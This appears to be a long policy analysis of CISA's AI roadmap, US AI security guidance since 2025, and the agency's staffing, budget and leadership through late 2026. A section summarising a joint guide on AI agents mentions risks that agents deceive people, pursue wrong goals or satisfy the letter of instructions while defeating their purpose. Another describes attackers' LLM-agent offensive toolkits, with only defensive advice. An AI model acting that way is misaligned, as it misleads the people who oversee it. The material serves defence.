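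CISA held the two tabletop exercises it had planned for 2024, in which participants talked through an imagined emergency. The first lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. In the second, CISA tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and infrastructure organizations that were adopting AI. The aims included finding out how companies would respond to a multistage attack and what information they and the government would need from each other, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

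The result was the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA (2025) released on January 14, 2025, six days before the inauguration and a couple of weeks after its late-2024 target. The playbook sets out voluntary procedures for sharing information about threats to AI systems.

The plan seems to have narrowed. In the Q&A, CISA had called the document an "AI incident response playbook". Judging by CISA's press release announcing it, the finished version mainly covers how AI developers, providers and users can share information about an incident. Sharing information is only one part of responding to an attack, but companies needed the government most for that part.

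The roadmap measured this line of effort by the number of publications and engagements, and by that measure it succeeded. CISA was more careful when it released the playbook, writing that the procedures could help protect organizations "if adopted". One would need to know how many reports companies had sent CISA, and what the agency did with the information, to tell whether companies had adopted the procedures.

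The playbook is still on the rewritten AI page, but it asks companies to share information with CISA, so it depends on someone there to receive and use it. Some people in industry have complained that they no longer know whom to contact at CISA. If those complaints apply to AI incidents, the playbook has lost much of its value even though its text is unchanged. Whether JCDC.AI still meets matters more than whether the playbook is online, but the public material on the playbook and the exercises does not show whether it does.

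### Policy work and staff

Under the fourth line of effort, CISA mainly promised to take part in others' policy work. Its objectives included attending interagency meetings and keeping its priorities in line with government-wide AI policy. These promises were so general that they were almost impossible to break; after January 2025, for example, CISA could keep the second by following Trump's policy instead of Biden's. CISA also made a more specific promise to co-sign guidance with allies, and it has continued to do so.

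The fifth line of effort, on workforce expertise, fared worst. CISA did provide training, including a required AI course for employees mentioned in its December 2024 inventory. But it wanted a workforce with AI expertise that it "hires, trains, and retains", and it then lost about a third of its employees, including its chief AI officer. That total doesn't show how many AI specialists left, and without a starting figure for AI expertise, even CISA would find it hard to calculate the loss.

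### How CISA retired the roadmap

CISA kept the roadmap online. The current copy has "ARCHIVE" stamped on its pages, and its web address contains the date April 2025. That is probably when CISA uploaded the stamped version, though it may have decided to retire the document earlier.

CISA doesn't appear to have given a specific reason for archiving its *Roadmap for AI*. The document's page has only a general notice that the archive holds "outdated information that may not reflect current policy or programs".

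CISA removed the roadmap from its list of AI publications but kept the other six items, including the January 2025 playbook. The updated list, on the rewritten AI page, dates from May 2025 or later, because it includes that month's guidance on securing AI data.

The introduction also changed. The older version described CISA as helping to achieve "the Administration's goal of ensuring that AI is safe, secure, and resilient". The newer version calls CISA's mission "critical to maintaining global AI dominance", a phrase that echoes Trump's Executive Order 14179. The new administration's policy clearly influenced the rewrite, but it did not lead CISA to remove advice from the Biden years. Readers could still find that era's guides, one on developing AI securely and one on deploying it securely.

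Neither list included the 2024 guidelines for infrastructure owners, possibly because DHS published them. A water company that started with CISA's list would have missed the document the government had written for companies like it.

By April 2025, the roadmap's dates had passed and Executive Order 14110, which it relied on, had been revoked. Both were good reasons to retire it. The roadmap cited the order in its first sentence, and Nextgov's *CISA releases roadmap to guide its AI efforts* reported that Easterly said at the launch that the plan would further one of the order's main goals. The plan expired only twenty days before the revocation, so the timing can't show which reason counted for more. The review Trump ordered of work done under the order could also have played a part, but nobody had to publish its results.

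### The missing successor

The closest thing to a new plan is "CISA 2030", a ten-page agency-wide strategy that CISA published on October 26, 2026. According to Starks (2026), in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*, it has three parts, titled "defend", "harden" and "prevail", and largely reaffirms the agency's existing roles. Geller (2026) noted in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the strategy mentions AI only briefly.

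One aim of CISA 2030 is to lead "the assessment and rapid deployment of emerging technology for cybersecurity", according to *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (Coker, 2026). This resembles the roadmap's first line of effort, using AI as a tool for defenders. The second line, protecting AI systems themselves, has no obvious equivalent. The closest match is an objective on software security guidance, which would cover AI if CISA still regards AI systems as a type of software.

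In the meantime, CISA still had its *FY2024-2026 Cybersecurity Strategic Plan*, which was published in 2023 and ran until the end of September 2026. The plan included an objective to "understand and reduce cybersecurity risks posed by emergent technologies". One objective is a weak substitute for the roadmap's 24, but it gave staff a basis for continuing to work on AI.

There is a reasonable case that all this was routine. The roadmap had its end date in its title, and archiving an expired plan is ordinary. CISA had always said that its AI work built on its existing cybersecurity programs, and an agency that believes AI is software may not need a separate plan for it. The lack of one could even be a sign of progress if AI had become part of everybody's job.

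However, when CISA's general strategy ran out in September 2026, the agency published a new one within a month. It has gone almost two years without replacing the AI roadmap, and in that time AI has become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The roadmap's expiry may have been routine, but it is hard to see the long gap since then the same way. The gap could reflect a staff shortage, a deliberate choice to concentrate on core duties or the transfer of AI work to other parts of government, but CISA has not said which.

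The lack of a plan also makes CISA harder to hold to account. A public list of objectives, even one with weak measures, lets outsiders ask what happened to each one. The public knows about the long delay to the sector risk assessments largely because GAO tracks its recommendations and publishes their status. No outside auditor seems to be doing the same for AI flaws in the disclosure process or for JCDC.AI.

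CISA 2030 may fill part of the gap. Starks reported that CISA would begin a review of its core services within 60 days of publishing the strategy, or by late December 2026. According to Coker, CISA has also promised to set out within 180 days, or by late April 2027, how it will carry out the strategy and measure the results.

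## AI security guidance published since January 2025

US agencies kept publishing AI security guidance after January 2025 and based most of it on their guidance from 2023 and 2024. The pace slowed in 2025 and recovered in 2026. The newer documents cover more specific problems, including AI in industrial equipment, AI agents and attackers who use AI. The clearest change is that agencies have been calling the technology "super intelligence" since autumn 2026.

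### What the agencies published

In November 2023, CISA and the UK published joint guidelines aimed "primarily at providers of AI systems" (CISA, 2023). In January 2024, CISA joined an Australian-led guide for organizations that use AI (CISA, 2024). An NSA-led joint guide followed in April 2024 for organizations that run AI systems built by others (CISA, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024).

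DHS published two AI documents for critical infrastructure in 2024. The first was a set of guidelines in April, which SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* credited to CISA rather than DHS. The second was a November framework on who is responsible for what when infrastructure companies use AI. CISA lists the framework in *Partner AI Publications*.

| Date | Document | Lead | Other US agencies | Main audience |
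|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 26–27, 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | UK cyber agency and CISA | NSA, FBI | Providers of AI systems |
| Jan. 23, 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australian cyber agency | CISA, FBI, NSA | Organizations that use AI |
| Apr. 15, 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA AI Security Center | CISA, FBI | Organizations running AI that others built |
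| Late Apr. 2024 | Safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure | DHS | CISA | Infrastructure owners and operators |
| Nov. 2024 | *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* | DHS | None | Suppliers and users of AI in infrastructure |
| Jan. 14, 2025 | *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* | CISA | Federal partners | AI providers, developers and adopters |
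| **Jan. 20, 2025** | **Change of administration** | | | |
| May 22, 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA AI Security Center | CISA, FBI | Organizations that use AI, including defense companies, federal agencies and infrastructure operators |
| Dec. 3, 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | CISA and Australian cyber agency | NSA, FBI | Infrastructure owners and operators |
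| Apr. 30–May 1, 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Australian cyber agency | CISA, NSA | Organizations that build or run AI agents |
| Oct. 2026 | Guidance for frontier AI developers | CISA, NSA and CAISSI | None | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Nov. 30, 2026 | *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* | CISA | None | Anyone defending a network |

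In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI published voluntary guidance for the companies developing the most advanced AI models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

Two other joint documents from 2026 were mainly warnings. CISA's Andersen and David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, signed the June statement on AI-driven threats. According to CyberScoop, the agencies expected the most advanced models to transform both attack and defense and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about Chinese companies copying US models.

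### Did the pace change?

The answer depends on the starting date and on which documents one counts. The narrow count below includes only joint guidance for people who build, run or use AI. The wide count adds the two DHS documents from 2024 and, for 2026, the two warnings and CISA's November alert.

| | Nov. 14, 2023 to Jan. 19, 2025 | Jan. 20, 2025 to Dec. 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 14 months | 22½ months |
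| Narrow count | 4 | 4 |
| Narrow count per year | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Wide count | 6 | 7 |
| Wide count per year | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Both rates fell by more than a quarter. But the first period begins with the roadmap's publication, just before three joint guides came out in quick succession, which raises its rate. CISA's older list of AI publications has no joint documents from before November 2023. If the first period began in January 2023, the narrow rate would be about two a year, almost the same as the rate since Trump took office.

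Nine months passed between the joint document of April 2024 and the next one, the playbook. The longest gap in joint guidance since then has been about six and a half months, from May to December 2025. The wide count includes only two documents from 2025 after the inauguration and five from 2026, four of which have appeared since June.

CISA led or co-led two of the four documents in the narrow count before the change of administration and two of the four after it. This fits neither the prediction that CISA would draft less and co-sign more nor the prediction that the NSA would take over. But with only four documents in each period, a single document could change this result.

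Work on some of the new guidance may also have begun under Biden. The May 2025 guide came out four months after the inauguration and expanded on one from April 2024. The December 2025 principles are better evidence that the work continued after the change of administration. They cite an August 2025 CISA draft on software bills of materials, which are lists of the components in a piece of software, so someone was still working on the text after many of the year's departures from CISA. The agentic AI guide and the November 2026 alert came later still.

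Counting documents also gives a 30-page guide the same weight as a two-page alert, and it leaves out advice about AI in general security documents. In the December 2025 principles, the agencies wrote that "AI systems are software systems" and that the minimum contents of a bill of materials are the same for AI as for other software. By that reasoning, CISA's August 2025 draft was partly AI guidance, but a count like this one would exclude it.

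These numbers do not show whether anyone followed the advice. CISA's notice about the agentic guide invited readers to take an anonymous survey, which could show whether they liked the guide. To find out whether it made anyone safer, CISA would need to know how organizations had set up their AI agents before and after reading it.

### The two guides from 2025

The NSA's AI Security Center released the data security guide, according to NSA (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defense companies, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and infrastructure operators.

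The guide, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), starts from the fact that a machine learning model gets its rules for making decisions from data. Someone who can change the data can therefore change how the model behaves without touching its code. The agencies describe three main risks:

- The data supply chain, meaning inaccurate or malicious material in data or models that come from somebody else.
- Poisoned data, which an attacker has altered on purpose.
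- Data drift, in which the data a model meets in use gradually stops resembling the data it learned from.

Much of the advice applies established security methods to AI datasets. Several of the ten recommended practices concern encryption, access controls, secure storage and secure deletion. The agencies also recommend recording where data came from and having anyone who changes a dataset digitally sign the new version, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

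A digital signature can show that a dataset hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that the data was sound to begin with. The agencies tell organizations to check data for malicious or inaccurate material "as much as possible" before taking it in, which is hard with billions of web pages. They also suggest that customers require suppliers to formally certify that their data or model is free from known compromised data. A large federal buyer may be able to insist on that, but a small company using a popular model probably can't.

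The December 2025 principles cover operational technology, such as the systems that control pumps, generators and traffic signals. The NSA said it was "joining" CISA and the Australian agency in releasing them (NSA (2025)), which supports CISA's claim that it shared the lead.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains the risks of AI, then advises operators to consider whether an established tool would do the job before they buy something more complex. In its worked example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company has to set targets beforehand, including a 25 percent cut in downtime, and limit the share of network capacity the data uses.

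The agencies distinguish predictive models, which typically run close to the equipment, from large language models, which are typically used in business offices. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can produce plausible but false information. This is unusually direct for joint guidance, and an engineer could cite it when turning down a vendor.

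Other advice limits the damage when AI fails or an attacker compromises it. Operators should send data out of the equipment network to the AI system, so that the system doesn't need permanent access to that network. They should keep a person involved in control decisions, be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, and make sure staff keep the skills to run the plant by hand.

The acknowledgments list BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and "Australian critical infrastructure organizations" as contributors, but no US-based infrastructure operator. Former officials have said that some operators lost touch with CISA in 2025. The list is consistent with that complaint but is weak evidence for it, because American operators may have commented without asking for credit.

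### The agentic AI guide

The 30-page *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* is the first cybersecurity guidance on AI agents from the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). These agents usually have a large language model at their core. The guide is for organizations that design, develop, deploy or operate them, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

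An ordinary chatbot produces text, and a person normally checks it before anything happens. An agent may send the email, change the database or approve the payment itself. A mistake or a successful trick therefore has consequences before anybody has looked at it. NSA's summary groups the risks under five headings:

- **Privilege.** An agent with more access than it needs makes any single break-in worse. If a company's scheduling agent can also read payroll records, tricking the agent exposes the payroll.
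- **Design and configuration.** Poor initial choices, such as careless settings for what an agent may reach, create weaknesses.
- **Behavior.** An agent may pursue the wrong goal, satisfy the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, deceive people or develop abilities that nobody expected.
- **Structure.** Connections between agents and other systems give attackers more ways in and let failures spread.
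- **Accountability.** It can be hard to work out afterward why an agent did something, which complicates audits and compliance.

The most notable addition is the behavior heading, which covers deception and misplaced goals. AI safety researchers have long worried about these problems, but cybersecurity guidance usually deals with outside attackers. *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from New Zealand's cyber agency (NCSC-NZ), confirms that the guide covers both threats to AI agents and risks from the agents' own behavior. The US government removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing center in 2025, but less than a year later two of its security agencies endorsed advice on handling deceptive AI.

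The main recommendation is to give agents limited freedom and expand it slowly. Organizations should not grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should begin with low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, according to CDO Magazine, and keep reassessing as they expand. Strong identity management helps because an organization that can distinguish each agent's actions from its staff's can limit, investigate or switch off one agent without disrupting everything else.

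The AI company TinyFish quoted a sentence that advises organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature. For example, an organization might let an agent draft invoices but require a person to release the payments. This saves less time than full automation, but the organization can cancel a bad batch before any money is sent.

This approach should stay useful longer than advice tied to particular models, because it doesn't depend on predicting how an agent will fail. It is also expensive, since the agencies call for comprehensive threat modeling, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments. A small hospital or water company may have nobody to do this work. For them, the advice to restrict access and start small is probably the most useful part.

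Andersen presented the guide as part of Trump's policy, saying in a statement quoted by CDO Magazine that CISA supported the adoption of AI that "aligns with President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America and is cyber secure". The advice still fits the earlier guides' approach. In its summary, the NSA describes AI security as something to handle within established cybersecurity practice, which was also CISA's position in 2023.

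### The November 2026 alert

Most of the earlier joint guidance was about protecting AI systems. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) instead explains how to protect any network from attackers who use AI agents.

An agentic offensive framework is a toolkit that uses large language model agents to carry out stages of a cyberattack. CISA named five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA said it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies; state, local, tribal and territorial governments; and critical infrastructure organizations.

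CISA's central point was that these tools let attackers work faster, hit more organizations and try more routes into each one, while using the same techniques and looking for the same weaknesses as before. A company with an unpatched server might once have escaped because no attacker had time to find it, but it can no longer count on that.

Most of the defenses CISA recommended are familiar. It told organizations to take systems off the public internet where possible, install security updates promptly, use login methods that resist phishing, give each account only the access it needs and divide networks into separate sections. It referred them to Binding Operational Directive 26-04 for deciding which updates to install first. The directive is mandatory for federal civilian agencies and advisory for everyone else.

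Some of the advice deals more directly with automation. CISA advised defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, since the toolkits may contact outside services during an attack. It recommended storing logs on a separate, protected system so that an intruder can't alter them. It also recommended deciding in advance who may take containment measures, and testing those measures. This is sensible if an attack moves faster than a company can find someone to authorize a response.

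Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, likewise reported that the alert described the same protections with greater urgency. If the attackers' methods are the same, new defenses would only have distracted people from the ones that work, though organizations that had ignored this advice for years might still not follow it.

The alert has clearer weaknesses. CISA did not say how many incidents there were or how often the attackers succeeded, and it did not describe any individual case. Readers who wanted technical details had to follow links to an FBI notice about ARTEX and to material from Google, Microsoft, Canada and the UK. Microsoft's post, about criminals using ARTEX against the financial sector, had come out on November 6, more than three weeks before the alert.

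The alert offers evidence for both sides of the dispute over CISA's condition. The agency was still responding to incidents in several parts of the country's government and infrastructure, and it turned that experience into practical advice. The alert came late and relied on other organizations' analysis, which fits the critics' view that CISA was lagging behind events. However, linking to good existing work can be efficient, and the alert doesn't show how much CISA told affected organizations privately before November 30.

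### Which ideas carried over

The agencies continued to use earlier guidance, whatever the outcome of the review of work done under Executive Order 14110. The May 2025 guide explicitly builds on the NSA's April 2024 guide. The December 2025 principles refer readers to both guides, the November 2023 guidelines and CISA's January 2025 playbook.

Lifecycle security is the clearest example of continuity. It means protecting an AI system at every stage, from design to daily operation, instead of adding security at the end. The November 2023 guidelines divided this work into four stages, which the later guides adapted.

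| November 2023 guidelines | December 2025 principles | May 2026 agentic guide |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Secure design | Designing secure agents |
| Secure development | Secure procurement or development | Developing secure agents; managing third-party components |
| Secure deployment | Secure deployment | Deploying agents securely |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Secure operation and maintenance | Operating agents securely |

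Infrastructure operators usually buy AI, so the 2025 version added procurement to development. Agents rely on outside tools and services, so these got their own heading in 2026. The May 2025 guide also follows a lifecycle, but uses the six stages in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

The later guidance also kept the secure by design principle, but shifted the emphasis from what makers should do to what buyers should demand. Under the roadmap, in the copy archived by CISA (2025), makers were to take "ownership of security outcomes for customers". In the December 2025 principles, the agencies told infrastructure operators to "demand AI systems that are secure by design". They suggested contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI in their products, warn customers if it might give improper advice and let operators switch AI features off.

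This is a practical way to apply the principle, because a voluntary guide can't compel vendors but customers can refuse to buy from them. It also puts some of the burden back on customers, which secure by design was meant to avoid. A large electricity company can negotiate terms like these, but a small one may have to accept the standard contract.

Ideas that the agencies dropped are harder to find. The best candidate is the DHS work on critical infrastructure. The December 2025 principles list sixteen resources, including British and European standards, but omit both 2024 DHS documents, which were written for the same readers. One possible reason is that Executive Order 14110 required the April 2024 guidelines. The agencies may also have found the DHS documents too general for engineers.

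Ideas from the DHS guidelines persisted in later guidance that did not cite them. SecurityWeek reported that DHS had sorted AI risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design or implementation. The December 2025 principles address the last two, and CISA's November 2026 alert addresses the first. The DHS guidelines also drew on secure by design, and the security writer Paganini quoted them as calling it a "philosophy" for an organization's leaders.

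### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

CISA rewrote the introduction to its AI publications, adding a phrase about AI dominance and dropping the words "starting with being secure by design". The guides themselves changed much less, and the agencies kept using the terms "AI", "machine learning" and "large language models".

The December 2025 principles use "safety" more narrowly than earlier guidance, always to mean physical safety, such as preventing a dam or a chemical plant from harming people. Engineers who run such equipment normally use the word this way, and the agencies said they defined their terms to avoid confusion. The definition is not evidence of a political retreat from AI safety, particularly since the agentic guide addressed deceptive behavior five months later.

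The bigger step was Trump's order of September 29, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. The order defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The May and December 2025 guides take their definition of AI from the same law, so "AI" in those guides and "SI" in the later ones mean the same thing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser also had 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended in late November.

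The October guidance adopted "SI". CISA's November alert was less consistent. It said the attack toolkits use "super intelligence (SI) agents" but also described them as "large language model (LLM)-driven". The second description is more useful to a defender because it identifies the technology. Giella notes that in the industry, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A reader who knows only that meaning could conclude from the alert that criminals have acquired a superintelligence.

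The new term, "SI", may also make guidance harder to find. Older US guides use "AI", as do the Canadian advisory that CISA linked to in the alert and the titles of two of the NSA's joint guides. California has ordered its agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and state governments are among the organizations CISA was trying to warn. A California security officer who searches for "AI" advice could miss guidance that uses "SI" unless the search engine or someone at CISA connects the two terms.

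## CISA's staff, leadership and place in AI policy

CISA has about a third fewer employees than before Trump took office, and it has gone almost two years without a confirmed director. The White House has also sent mixed signals about what it wants from the agency. Trump's June 2026 order gave CISA new AI duties, but public accounts of the president's AI task force that autumn did not mention CISA. Official records support the staffing figures well, but most claims about CISA's influence come from unnamed sources or from officials defending their own record.

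### Headcount

The most reliable figures on CISA's staffing come from the government's personnel office. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) uses them to show how many people worked at CISA at the end of each fiscal year and in March 2026.

| Date | CISA employees |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 2,102 |
| September 2021 | 2,392 |
| September 2022 | 2,671 |
| September 2023 | 3,155 |
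| September 2024 | 3,395 |
| September 2025 | 3,178 |
| March 2026 | 2,285 |

CISA lost 1,110 people between September 2024 and March 2026, or 33 percent, which matches the widely reported loss of a third. The headcount series has no figure for January 2025. In mid-2025 an employee told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA had lost about 1,000 people and was "down to around 2,200", which implies about 3,200 before the losses. Press reports often give a starting figure of 3,300, which may come from the 3,294 full-time equivalents in CISA's 2025 budget. A full-time equivalent is 2,080 hours of work a year, so the budget figure is not a count of employees.

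The employee's estimate and the official count agree more closely on the size of the staff loss than on its timing. The employee estimated that 1,000 people had left by mid-2025, but the official count fell by only 217 in the year to September 2025 and then by 893 in the next six months. The most likely reason is that people who accept a buyout can stop working months before they leave the payroll. If so, CISA lost their help well before the official count fell. The personnel office also changed its reporting system in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service noted that some observers worry about inconsistencies between the old and new data.

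Most of the departures were at least formally voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive reported in January 2026 that at least 998 employees had left or moved elsewhere since Trump took office, 65 of them through forced reassignments to other agencies. About 774 had taken buyouts, including early retirement, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). Employees choose whether to take a buyout, and those with the best offers elsewhere, who likely include AI security specialists, have the most reason to accept.

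CISA had grown fast, as the administration can fairly point out. In March 2026 it was still larger than in September 2020 and less than 5 percent smaller than in September 2021. These figures are little help in judging whether CISA has enough people now, because in 2021 it had no AI roadmap to carry out and no attackers with AI agents to defend against.

### Where the losses fell

Public figures on CISA's staff losses by division are incomplete. The largest reported loss is in the Cybersecurity Division, where nearly 200 people had left by mid-2025, according to TechTarget. The largest reported percentage loss is among the cybersecurity advisers, a field team that helps organizations around the country use federal services. The team shrank by 41 percent, from 164 people to about 97.

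In October 2025 the administration laid off more CISA staff, including people in the Infrastructure Security division and the Stakeholder Engagement division, which runs many of the agency's partnerships with companies, states and other countries. A DHS spokesperson told Axios that the layoffs were "part of getting CISA back on mission."

Small organizations are likely to feel these losses most. James Lewis, the former cyber diplomat, told McKay (2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*) about small utilities where one employee handles cybersecurity in his spare time. Such a utility is unlikely to work through a 30-page document on AI agents without help.

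In late August 2026, CISA ended six types of free security assessment that its regional staff had offered to infrastructure operators. CISA said it was removing redundant services, while McKay linked the decision to shortages of staff and money, and both explanations could be true.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI specialists who left CISA. Cybersecurity Dive wrote in June 2026 that the agency had lost "many key experts in areas such as AI security", but gave no number. The headcount also excludes contractors, many of whom stopped working for CISA in 2025 after it abruptly canceled their contracts. The agency therefore lost more labor than the one-third drop in headcount suggests, though how much more is unclear.

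### What Trump proposed and Congress did

Trump has twice asked Congress to make CISA smaller. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, he proposed cutting almost $500 million from its budget and reducing its funded positions from 3,732 to 2,649, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Lawmakers settled on a smaller cut of about $300 million from the year before, which left CISA with $2.6 billion, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). They didn't pass the bill until April 30, 2026, when DHS had been partially shut down since February 14 because of a dispute over immigration enforcement.

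The extra money came too late to keep employees who had already left. CISA had 2,285 employees in March, fewer than Trump had asked Congress to fund. Agencies rarely fill every position, but CISA had filled about nine in ten in 2024. At that rate, Trump's proposal would have left it with about 2,400 people.

Trump's proposal for fiscal 2027 came out on April 3, before Congress had settled the 2026 budget. The headline figure was a cut of $707 million. CyberScoop found a cut of $361 million in another budget document and suggested that the two might use different starting points. AFCEA, a defense technology association, put the net reduction at more than $385 million after internal adjustments and transfers. The Congressional Research Service compared the requested $2.49 billion with three baselines:

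| Compared with | Amount | Change in the 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| What Congress provided for 2025 | $2.87 billion | $386 million less |
| What Congress provided for 2026 | $2.61 billion | $118 million less |
| What Trump requested for 2026 | $2.38 billion | $109 million more |

The 2025 comparison best shows how far CISA would shrink from its old size, and the 2026 comparison shows what it would lose next. Both slightly understate the cut to CISA's existing work because the request includes $44 million for research, most of it for work that the administration wanted to transfer from the DHS office on weapons of mass destruction.

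The proposal would also remove 867 positions, or 766 full-time equivalents (news reports use both figures). Many of those jobs were already empty, so fewer people would be laid off than positions removed. The request would still fund 2,865 positions, 580 more than the number of people CISA had in March. It would abolish 301 posts left vacant by earlier departures and add 137 "critical positions", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

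Other parts of the request would cut services as well as vacant jobs. CISA expected to perform about 240 fewer penetration tests, in which staff try to break into an organization's systems to find weaknesses. It would lose 71 field advisers but gain 50 junior coordinators to assist its main contacts in the states. The Stakeholder Engagement Division would close, except for one team that supports eight infrastructure sectors. CISA would also save $18 million by giving fewer employees extra pay for cybersecurity skills, which could make it harder to compete with AI companies for staff. AI specialists might still qualify for extra pay, because CISA would keep bonuses for critical jobs that require unusual qualifications.

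The Office of Management and Budget described the budget request as restoring CISA to its "original mission" of securing cyberspace and protecting critical infrastructure. The request also aimed to end "weaponization and waste", a reference to the old dispute over social media posts, according to SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million*. Those complaints might explain the plan to close CISA's 14-person election security team, but not why an agency returning to infrastructure protection would test fewer infrastructure companies' defenses.

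Congress had not decided on the 2027 request by late November. A DHS spending bill had reached the full House Appropriations Committee in June, but the government was running on temporary funding that would last until December 11, 2026.

### The plan to hire again

The administration changed course on staffing within weeks of proposing the 2027 cuts. In May 2026, Axios relayed a report that Andersen had told employees CISA would hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" jobs. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that DHS planned to rebuild parts of CISA, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

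The plan has since grown. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that by November roughly 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and CISA intended to hire at least 600 more. If CISA hired all 1,000 and lost nobody, it would have almost 3,300 employees, nearly as many as before the cuts. That is also about 420 more than the positions Trump requested for 2027, so CISA will need additional positions unless many of the recruits only replace people who leave.

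Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, saw the same conflict. He told McKay that the hiring was "not durable" while the administration was proposing deeper cuts, and called the approach "deeply confused". Mullin's statement in June that CISA was about half-staffed supports this criticism. Taken literally, it means that CISA needed around 4,600 people, far more than it had under Biden. Mullin was probably speaking loosely, but even then his statement is hard to reconcile with a request for 2,865 positions.

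Hiring can restore CISA's headcount faster than its experience. The 400 candidates were not yet employees in November, and new advisers will have to get to know the companies in their area. The effect on AI guidance also depends on which jobs CISA fills first. Andersen said in August that the agency was "ruthlessly prioritizing" its new hires, but the public hiring totals don't show how many are for AI work.

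### Acting directors and a contested nominee

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Easterly left in January 2025. Sean Plankey, Trump's first nominee, withdrew in 2026 after months without a confirmation vote. Madhu Gottumukkala was acting director until February 2026, when Andersen took over, according to Matishak's *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (2026).

In November 2026, Trump made his second nomination, Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir. CISA had by then gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). At his hearing on November 19, LoSapio promised to give senators an analysis of the "gaps" at the agency and to give defenders better tools, including AI. He would not say that CISA needed a larger budget,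 but said he would ask for one if his analysis supported it.

That is a reasonable position for someone who hasn't yet worked at the agency, but it left senators with little idea of his plans. Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, described the answers as evasive. LoSapio also declined to say who won the 2020 election and denied that there was an attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

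Those answers may keep him from getting the job. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to place holds on the nomination, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A hold is a senator's objection to a quick vote on a nomination. It doesn't defeat the nominee, but time is short because Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Andersen was still leading CISA as of late November.

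CISA also lost officials below the director in 2026. McKay listed its chief information officer, Bob Costello; a leader of its Cybersecurity Division, Shelly Hartsook; and its head of human resources, Kevin Diana, among those who had resigned or been forced out. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* that the head of infrastructure security moved to the National Cyber Director's office in June, as CISA was preparing to hire hundreds of people.

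Sean Cairncross, the administration's main voice against AI regulation in cybersecurity, left as National Cyber Director in November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in until the Senate confirms a successor, and Trump intends to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Andersen and Clayton both have the authority to act, so a former senior official exaggerated in telling Sabin that constant turnover meant the country had "no cyber leadership team in place". But CISA was already negotiating its role in AI policy under an acting director, and now the White House cyber office has one too.

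### The chief AI officer

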